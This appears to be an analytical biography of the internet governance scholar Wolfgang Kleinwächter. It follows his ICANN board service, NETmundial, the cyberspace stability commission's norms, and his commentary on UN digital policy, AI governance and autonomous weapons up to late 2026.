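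His council term was about to expire when Judith Vazquez left the ICANN board in October 2013 without explaining why. On 15 November the NomCom appointed him to replace her with immediate effect. Murphy (2013), in *Kleinwächter joins ICANN board*, reported the news on the trade site Domain Incite and called it a "rare insider appointment", since the committee regularly looks outside ICANN for directors. The description is fair, because Kleinwächter had attended 45 ICANN meetings and had chaired the committee that chose him. Choosing an insider was also practical, since Vazquez's term had only eleven months left and a newcomer would have spent much of that time learning the job. Because of the rule he had defended, it is not known whether the committee considered any outsiders.

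User representatives saw the appointment differently. In *ICANN News Alert*, Ludwig (2013) wrote to the mailing list of At-Large's European branch that Kleinwächter was now the second member of "our community" on the board. Ludwig would have found that almost unimaginable a few years earlier.

Vazquez's seat ran until the annual meeting of October 2014, and the committee had already announced its choices for the next full terms in August. Kleinwächter stayed only because another director, Olga Madruga-Forti, resigned at the last moment. ICANN announced her departure on 15 October, and the next day the committee gave him the rest of her term (Tonkin (2014), *The 2014 Nominating Committee Announces Selection of Wolfgang Kleinwächter*). Under the timetable in ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Revisions to Effectuate Alignment of Board Member Terms* (2012), the term for Vazquez's Seat 8 ended in 2014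 and the term for Madruga-Forti's Seat 2 in 2015, so the change of seat gave him one more year without a break in service.

Murphy (2015) reported in *Three new ICANN directors started today* that he left the board on 22 October 2015, at the end of the Dublin meeting. The NomCom had filled its three expiring seats with a Salvadoran registry manager, a former Dutch politician and one sitting director, George Sadowsky. Term limits had not forced Kleinwächter out, since ICANN does not count time spent filling a vacancy towards its limit of three consecutive terms. Either he did not apply for a full term or the committee preferred others. It had received 81 applications for nine posts and, as always, did not publish the applicants' names.

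### The end of American oversight

Much of the board's work was routine. Its agenda for 28 September 2015, recorded in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2015), included a contract for a meeting venue, insurance rules for companies that sell domain names, GNSO recommendations on translating contact data and plans for further rounds of new domains. It also included a withdrawal from the reserve fund to pay for the largest project of those years, the IANA transition.

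The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is the old name for the work of keeping the internet's central registries of names, addresses and technical codes. ICANN did this work under a contract with the US government. In February 2014 the European Commission called for making the arrangement global, and on 14 March the US government announced that it was ready to give up its role. It asked ICANN to organise a plan with everyone concerned and ruled out any plan that would hand the US role to other governments or an intergovernmental body.

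The technical side was fairly easy, because the registries already worked well. It was harder to replace the US government's theoretical power to take the contract away from ICANN, a threat that had helped to keep the board in check. In August 2015 a working group from across ICANN proposed that its constituent groups jointly become the corporation's sole legal member, with strong rights over the board under Californian law. The board objected and offered binding arbitration. The compromise let the groups remove directors and reject budgets and changes to the bylaws, without making them a member. ICANN sent the plan to the US government in March 2016, five months after Kleinwächter had left the board, and the contract ended on 1 October.

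He was a director during the main dispute over the board's power. That October he wrote on an ICANN mailing list that he had always presented the NomCom as the most democratic part of the organisation. Someone replied, "But, is it accountable?" (ICANN, 2015). The compromise partly addressed that question by allowing ICANN's groups to remove directors the NomCom had chosen.

Midway through his term, Kleinwächter answered a long list of questions in writing for a hearing on internet governance, held by the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs on 2 July 2014 (*Fragenkatalog für die öffentliche Anhörung des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda*, 2014). He argued that the American withdrawal did not justify a new organisation, because the existing bodies had coped with growth from three million to three billion users in twenty years. He quoted the same English proverb he had used to defend the NomCom,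 "if it isn't broken, don't fix it". He did want better supervision. Since 2009, teams drawn largely from ICANN's own stakeholder groups had reviewed its accountability and transparency, and he suggested making the review team permanent and widening its mandate.

The final plan went further than this. He had asked for stronger reviews, but the plan gave ICANN's groups enforceable powers. It also created an affiliate with its own board to run the registries. It still kept ICANN in charge and governments in an advisory role, which were the points he cared about most.

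Kleinwächter rejected the idea, then popular in Germany, of a special "international law of the net". He argued that existing international law applied online, and that a separate code could weaken it and put intergovernmental organisations at the top of a new hierarchy. To support this, he claimed that the 2005 UN definition of internet governance gives all stakeholders equal rights to take part in decisions. That overstates the definition, which contains the disputed phrase "respective roles". He was franker about the weaknesses of the multistakeholder model, which he called an experiment. He acknowledged that nobody had settled what made the non-governmental participants legitimate, who supervised them, or what "rough consensus" meant.

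The evidence describes him only as a professor at Aarhus. He mentioned that five Germans had sat on the ICANN board since 2000, but not that he was on it at the time. The committee members may well have known this, but later readers may not, and it is relevant to his claim that the model is "without alternative" for managing the internet.

### NETmundial and its Initiative

In the same evidence he praised NETmundial, a conference held in São Paulo ten weeks earlier, on 23 and 24 April 2014. It came about because Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had disclosed mass surveillance by the United States, whose targets included Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. She protested at the UN in September 2013. ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, then went to see her, and they agreed to hold a meeting at which governments would not be the only negotiators.

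About 1,200 people from nearly a hundred countries came to NETmundial. The organisers had collected more than 180 written proposals, produced a draft and opened it to comments online. Governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic community took turns speaking, each at their own microphone. Small groups with members from every side then finished the text while others watched. The final statement was non-binding and contained a list of principles, including human rights and an open, unfragmented network, and a roadmap for reforming institutions.

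Kleinwächter thought NETmundial was the one case in which the different groups had truly shared a decision. The procedure supports his view, but Russia and Cuba objected to the outcome and India withheld its support. Many civil society groups were disappointed because the text was mild on surveillance and left network neutrality, the principle that providers treat all traffic alike, for later discussion. The statement was also non-binding, which made it easier to agree on than a treaty.

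He told the Bundestag that a "NetMundial Alliance" to carry out the roadmap deserved support, and that Germany should offer to host a second conference in 2018. ICANN, the World Economic Forum and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee founded the alliance later in 2014 as the NETmundial Initiative. It was meant to be a platform where people with a problem could find partners and money for a solution.

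The Initiative's founders planned a coordination council with permanent seats for themselves and offered another to the Internet Society, a non-profit close to the engineers who write internet standards. The Society refused in November 2014. Critics asked why a movement that had begun with an open conference needed reserved council seats and a partnership with the World Economic Forum, best known for its meetings of business leaders in Davos. The founders made some concessions, but the Initiative never gained the standing of the conference and closed in 2016.

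Kleinwächter was special ambassador of the NETmundial Initiative from 2014 to 2016. His biographical notes list the title but not his duties, so his influence on the project is unclear. For about a year he was also a director of ICANN, one of the organisations behind the initiative. The second conference he had hoped for did not take place until April 2024, and it was again in São Paulo.

### The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

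He had worked on the management of the internet, and next he joined a body concerned with protecting it from attack, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC). Two research institutes, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the EastWest Institute in New York, set up the commission with support from the Dutch government and others. Marina Kaljurand, a former Estonian foreign minister, was its first chair. The commissioners, more than two dozen former officials, engineers and academics, served as individuals and had no power to make binding decisions.

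A speaker note for the 2018 CYBERSEC forum dates Kleinwächter's membership of the commission from 2016, while the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, gives 2017 to 2021. The later start date is safer because the commission opened at the Munich Security Conference in February 2017. The earlier date may refer to an invitation.

The commission wrote norms, or voluntary standards of behaviour for states and others. Researchers prepared papers, the commissioners argued over wording at meetings around the world, and they asked for public comments on several drafts. The commission issued its first norm in New Delhi in November 2017. It concerned the "public core" of the internet, an idea the Dutch scholar Dennis Broeders had developed in 2015. Under the norm, states and non-state actors should not conduct or knowingly allow activity that "intentionally and substantially damages the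 general availability or integrity" of that core. The commission's definition of the core includes the routing of data, the systems of names and numbers, the cryptography that secures them and the physical cables.

An attack on the root servers would clearly break this norm. Spying on traffic without disrupting it probably would not, nor would a brief or accidental failure, because the damage must be intended and substantial. A government that blocks websites at home could also argue that the core as a whole still works. The narrow wording made the norm easier for states to accept, but it leaves out much of what users worry about.

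The final report, *Advancing Cyberstability*, appeared at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2019 and set out eight norms. Besides the public core, they cover election systems, tampering with products before sale, hijacking people's devices for attacks, handling and repairing software flaws, basic security hygiene and attacks by private actors. In a column on CircleID, Kleinwächter described managing cyberspace as "a question of war or peace". Like the UN working group's text, the report is collective and does not show which parts came from him.

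The public core norm spread furthest. The Paris Call of November 2018, a declaration that France started and many states and companies signed, repeats it almost word for word. The United States, Russia and China did not sign at first, but the United States joined in 2021. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 tasks the EU's cybersecurity agency with supporting the security of the "public core of the open internet". In 2021 two UN groups, one of them open to every member state, agreed that infrastructure essential to the internet's general availability or integrity deserves protection, though they avoided the commission's term "public core".

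None of these texts sets penalties, and the usual objection to such norms is that they can't be enforced. States can sign them and go on attacking through hackers whom they disown, and no court or inspectorate exists to establish who was responsible. The commissioners recognized the problem and called in their report for "predictable and meaningful consequences" for violators, but they had to leave those consequences to the same governments whose conduct they wanted to restrain. Supporters answer that a norm at least gives other states an agreed standard to cite when they accuse an attacker. This is useful, but only if those states are willing to make the accusation.

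## Commentary on UN digital policy, cyber conflict and AI

Kleinwächter has commented on these negotiations for years, often while taking part in them. Most of his commentary is on CircleID, a website for people who work on internet infrastructure and policy. By June 2026, his author page there showed about 1.28 million views of his posts, a large number for such a specialised subject, though views do not measure influence.

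### The yearly Outlook

On 3 January 2013, a few weeks after the Dubai conference, he published his first "Internet Governance Outlook". He has written one for every year since, 14 in all up to 2026.

He likes to work with scenarios. In the 2019 edition, the best case was three steps to "Cyber-Heaven" and the worst was three steps to "Cyber-Hell". The middle case was a mix of small "digital goodies" and small "digital disasters". He calls this muddling through "stumbling forward", a phrase he took from a speech Bill Clinton gave at an ICANN meeting in San Francisco in 2011. Nine of the 14 titles set two outcomes or forces against each other, and the 2023 title merges them into "coop-frontation".

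The 2014 edition offered three scenarios under a title about whether the year would bring good news, bad news or no news. In the worst one, more and more governments would define a "national Internet segment", censor it and put a firewall around it. To move between domains, users would need passwords that the authorities would hand out once a year.

The NETmundial statement and the American decision to give up oversight of ICANN were good news that year from Kleinwächter's point of view. But Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube for a time, and Russia passed a law requiring companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country. The UN talks on enhanced cooperation ended in deadlock. In August the General Assembly left the ten-year review of WSIS to governments, with only informal consultations for everyone else, which Kleinwächter called "sailing backwards". His worst case, in which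 people would need a password to leave a national domain, did not happen. He was right about the direction some governments were taking, but he greatly overstated how far they would get in a year.

Scenarios like these are hard to get wrong, because the middle one describes a mixture and most years bring one. They are more useful as a list of things to watch than as predictions. In the 2013 edition, Kleinwächter predicted more plainly that the debate on internet freedom would become sharper. It did, but mainly because of Snowden's disclosures that June, which he could not have foreseen.

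### From technical problem to battlefield

His tone has darkened since then. In his slides for a talk in Taipei on 12 May 2022, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he divided the internet's history into six "waves": military (1957–1970), academia (1970–1990), business (1990–2000), policy (2000–2010), society (2010–2020) and, since 2020, "geo-strategy", by which he means an arms race in cyberspace. He told his audience that internet governance used to be a technical problem with political implications and had become a political problem with a technical component.

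The scheme is a little too neat. Kleinwächter lists Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as an example of mistrust in the 2020s. But researchers discovered it in 2010, so states were already attacking each other online at the start of what he calls the society wave.

Kleinwächter compared the 2020s with the early Cold War but did not think it was simply returning, because today's rivals trade with each other and face common problems such as climate change, whereas the blocs of the 1950s had separate economies and an Iron Curtain between them. He thought a global "hot cyberwar" unlikely, expected a "very cold" peace and considered a mix of confrontation and cooperation most probable.

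Four years later this looks about right. In 2024 governments agreed on two parts of his best case, a UN convention on cybercrime and the Global Digital Compact (a non-binding UN agreement on digital policy). They have not agreed on another part, a ban on killer robots. A race to build AI weapons, which was part of his worst case, is under way.

His reports from the Munich Security Conference, and from the cybersecurity conference held alongside it, are gloomier. In 2025 he reported the "unpleasant message" that the rules of geopolitical conflict would govern cyberspace. The 2026 report is titled *Moving Into the Twilight Zone*, and CircleID's summary mentions faltering deterrence, eroding norms and the triumph of digital sovereignty over multistakeholder ideals. Some of the gloom comes from the venue, since people go to Munich to discuss threats. Even so, the reports are far more pessimistic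 than his Outlook for 2016, which began with a list of things governments had agreed on.

### The WSIS+20 review

He was more hopeful about WSIS+20, the summit's twenty-year review. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus, and he called it "a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape". Governments reaffirmed the 2005 definition of internet governance and made the IGF a permanent UN body. This was a gain because the forum had previously depended on periodic renewals, the last for ten years. But the negotiators put off the controversial issues, and more than a dozen states expressed dissatisfaction with the text. By May 2026 Kleinwächter was calling the consensus "as fragile as today's political landscape".

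He described the next steps in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). DENIC runs Germany's .de domain and publishes regular reports on internet policy. This one ends with his name and title, dates from about the start of July 2026, and appears to be his latest signed text on these subjects. DENIC's blog also lists a report on October 2026, but the listing gives no author.

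According to the July report, an expert meeting on the IGF's future produced 68 recommendations. One was to hold a "Government Dialogue" within existing formats instead of creating a separate track for governments. The worry was that a separate track might eventually turn the forum into an intergovernmental body with a mandate to negotiate, which several states have wanted since 2005.

### The statement of April 2026

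The Global Digital Compact also led to two UN bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reports each year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments and other groups. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve independently of any government or company. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel.

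Before the first Dialogue, the UN invited comments and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Kleinwächter's is dated 23 April 2026, and he reprinted it in his CircleID essay of late May. He begins by noting that AI governance has no agreed definition. He argues that the world had the same trouble with internet governance until the 2005 working group defined it, and he wants the scientific panel to propose a definition of AI governance.

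He is right about the confusion. Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who serves on ICANN's Nominating Committee, writes in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (2026) that people may use "AI governance" to mean the laws of Europe, China or the United States, government summits, or the rules a company writes for its own model. But the panel is an odd choice to write a definition, because its job is to assess scientific evidence. The 2005 group had explicit instructions to write one, and half its members came from the governments that would later have to accept it.

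In June 2026 the Kenyan co-chair of the IGF's advisory group proposed "Governing the Future of Intelligence" as the theme of that year's forum. Some members thought "governing" sounded too much like government, and others wondered whether "intelligence" meant they should invite the CIA.

Konstantinos Komaitis, formerly of the Internet Society, argues in *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026) that AI lacks the kind of shared aim that guided the internet. The internet's builders disagreed about many things but agreed that any network should be able to connect to any other, and standards and institutions grew up around that aim. He says AI has no such aim because governments can't agree whether it is mainly for economic growth, science, strategic dominance or commerce, or whether to accelerate or constrain it. Komaitis was writing about the Dialogue, not Kleinwächter, but his argument weakens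 the analogy with 2005. The working group could leave goals out of its definition because the internet already had a shared aim. A definition of AI governance that also left out goals might be accepted but settle very little.

#### What carries over from the internet

Kleinwächter takes three elements from the 2005 definition and argues that AI governance should involve all stakeholder groups, follow a philosophy of "sharing", and be "holistic", covering technical questions together with political, legal and ethical ones. Few people object to the holistic approach, but it rules out very little.

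The multistakeholder element is harder to transfer to AI. Mok explains that internet governance developed around unique resources. Every domain name has to lead to one place, so somebody has to coordinate the names, and the fees for them pay for ICANN and wide participation in it. AI has nothing comparable. He writes that people once aspired to "one world, one Internet", but nobody sane wants one world with one AI. He adds that most people in AI policy know nothing about internet governance and many have never heard of ICANN. Kleinwächter fairly presents a similar objection in his July report, noting that data and algorithms, unlike domain names, elude global coordination. Mok still wants bottom-up decisions and shared power in AI. He agrees with Kleinwächter on that ideal but objects that the internet offers little guidance on how to achieve it.

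In the internet debate of 2005, "sharing" referred to shared principles, norms and rules. For AI, the statement extends the word to open-source software and open data. Mok warns that open models have little to do with the internet's open standards. Computers need common standards to exchange data, but a closed AI model works well for the company that owns it. Openness has powerful supporters, including the Indian and Chinese governments, but it can conflict with Kleinwächter's demand for control of risks, since anyone can use a freely available model to cause harm.

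#### Why he thinks AI needs more rules

Kleinwächter thinks AI differs from the internet mainly in being riskier and more autonomous. On risk, he cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compared AI to a knife that can make other knives, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compared unregulated AI to a car without brakes or a steering wheel. He concludes that AI needs rules far more than the internet did. The technical community could run the internet from day to day without high risks, as ICANN has shown since American oversight ended in 2016.

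This contrast holds only if internet governance is defined narrowly, but earlier in the same statement he defends the broad definition. In 2022 he had called the internet itself a "risk factor for world peace". But the case for regulating AI does not depend on the comparison. The scientific panel warned in its preliminary report that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities.

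His point about autonomy is stronger, but he puts it oddly. He writes that an institution was always in charge of the internet's servers. An AI system normally has one in charge too, usually a company, a government or an army. The difference is that the institution may not be able to predict what the AI system will do.

Kleinwächter does not explain who would write the rules or enforce them, and the United States has refused to help. In February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the panel's members. Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracy and central control would keep AI from leading to a brighter future. That criticism does not apply to the Dialogue, which cannot bind anyone, but it has more force against a plan for global regulation.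 Kleinwächter calls the American position a big "but" and notes that two Americans sit on the panel, though as individuals. Without the United States, where many of the leading companies are based, global rules would leave out much of what he wants to regulate.

#### The liaisons

His last proposal is a modest one, that the IGF's advisory group and the scientific panel each send a liaison to the other to avoid duplicated work. He has a good case, because according to his July report, nobody on the panel except Ressa comes from internet governance, and the advisory group has just as few links to AI. If Mok is right that the two communities barely know each other, liaisons would be an easy way to connect them.

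Liaisons would do little about fragmentation, though, because they would connect only one AI policy platform to the IGF. In the same report, Kleinwächter counts seven such platforms with little connection between them, from the OECD's partnership on AI to a proposed Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai. He also counts a papal encyclical, which is arguably not a platform.

EuroDIG, the European conference he co-founded, adopted the idea in its messages of May 2026 and specified that the liaisons would have no vote. The IGF's advisory group met in Nairobi a month later and postponed the matter.

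### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, lists the recurring themes as closing the gap between rich and poor countries, building infrastructure and skills, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders and stakeholder groups. In the written submissions, governments had put capacity-building first, while most other groups had put safety first.

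Neither CADE's account nor ITU's release mentions liaisons or an agreed definition, so there is no evidence that the Dialogue took up either of Kleinwächter's proposals.

If Komaitis is right, the meeting also failed to meet Kleinwächter's multistakeholder standard. Komaitis reports that governments made the decisions, while companies, developers and civil society were consulted. American and Chinese officials attended but avoided serious commitments. A human rights advocate he quotes says that some leading AI developers were absent. Komaitis doesn't call the meeting a failure, because so many rival governments rarely discuss AI in one place, but he says the organisers confused consultation with shared responsibility. Kleinwächter had made a similar complaint about the UN's follow-up to WSIS.

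Readers who use the May essay as a record of these events should check its dates. For example, the British government's page on the Bletchley summit dates the summit to November 2023, and Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that Kleinwächter moderated that session at the Lillestrøm IGF on 26 June.

| Event | Date in the essay | Date elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
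| First AI summit, Bletchley | February 2023 | 1–2 November 2023 (British government) |
| Start of the IGF's policy network on AI | 2021 | 2023 (DENIC) |
| EU AI Act | 2025 | 2024 (DENIC) |
| IGF in Lillestrøm | July 2025 | June 2025 (Digital Watch) |
| WSIS+20 outcome | Both 15 and 16 December 2025 | Meeting scheduled for 16–17 December (his CircleID page) |
| Second Global Dialogue | June 2027 | May 2027 (CADE) |

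The last date may have been the planned one when he was writing. The July report corrects some of the other errors but adds a new one by stating that Ukraine voted against the panel's members. The Ukrainian statement he cites records an abstention.

### Autonomous weapons

In the April statement, his example of dangerous autonomy is a weapon that recognises a face and decides to kill. Autonomous weapon systems can select and attack a target without further human action. He has campaigned for several years for rules on these systems, and has moderated discussions of them at the 2024 IGF in Riyadh (Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*), at EuroDIG in May 2025 (Digital Watch's *Pre 10* (2025)) and in Lillestrøm.

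After Lillestrøm, 34 academics and internet experts from 21 countries issued the Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems, dated 4 August 2025. They timed it for the 80th anniversaries of the Potsdam Agreement and the bombing of Hiroshima, and modelled it on the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned of nuclear war. The signatories accept that autonomous weapons differ from nuclear ones because they allow targeted strikes. But they warn that losing human control could make it easier to start using force and lead to massive destruction. They ask world leaders to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. One signatory, the Polish law professor Joanna Kulesza, stresses in the Pulaski Foundation's *The Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the signatories do not demand a total ban.

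Kleinwächter signed the Call and publicised it in his CircleID post *Learning from History* (2025), where he credits the initiative to members of the Leibniz Society of Sciences, a learned society in Berlin. The list of signatories identifies six people as members of the society, but not him. He may well have helped to gather the names, because many are of people from earlier stages of his career, including Nordenstreng, Hamelink and Richter from IAMCR, Drake from the UN working group, and a former vice-chair of the ICANN board. Neither his post nor Kulesza's article identifies him as the Call's author.

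In the post, he suggests that world leaders in a way heeded the 1955 manifesto, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation is at least as good an explanation. Another weakness of the comparison is that inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can check how much a drone's software can do without human control.

Keeping a person involved may also achieve less than he hopes. In *Maschine am Abzug* (2026), Lena Rohrbach describes how people under time pressure tend to trust a computer's suggestions. Although a human formally made each decision, Israeli soldiers reportedly spent just 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, and often checked only whether the person was male.

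Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. More than 70 of them want binding rules, according to Rohrbach. In the last round of talks on a draft text, American and Russian delegates attacked even familiar wording, and the references to ethics and human rights were removed, along with a requirement that a human check targets generated by AI.

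The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from the conference that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

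The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of weakening it (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The campaigners have the better case, because the planned instrument has no settled legal status and any one of the 128 parties can block it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, a deadline Kleinwächter cited when he published the Potsdam Call.
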